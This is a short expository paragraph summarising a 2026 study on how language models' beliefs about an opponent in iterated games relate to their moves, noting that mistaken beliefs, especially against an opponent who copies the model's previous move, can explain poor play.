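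When models reason before they move, their beliefs seem to matter more. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), the model's moves were related to its belief about the opponent in most games, and accurate beliefs went with better moves. Against an opponent who copied the model's previous move, the model was wrong about its opponent at the end of almost half the rounds. A poor move in those rounds may follow logically from a mistaken belief, like a poker error that comes from a bad equity estimate rather than a misapplied rule.
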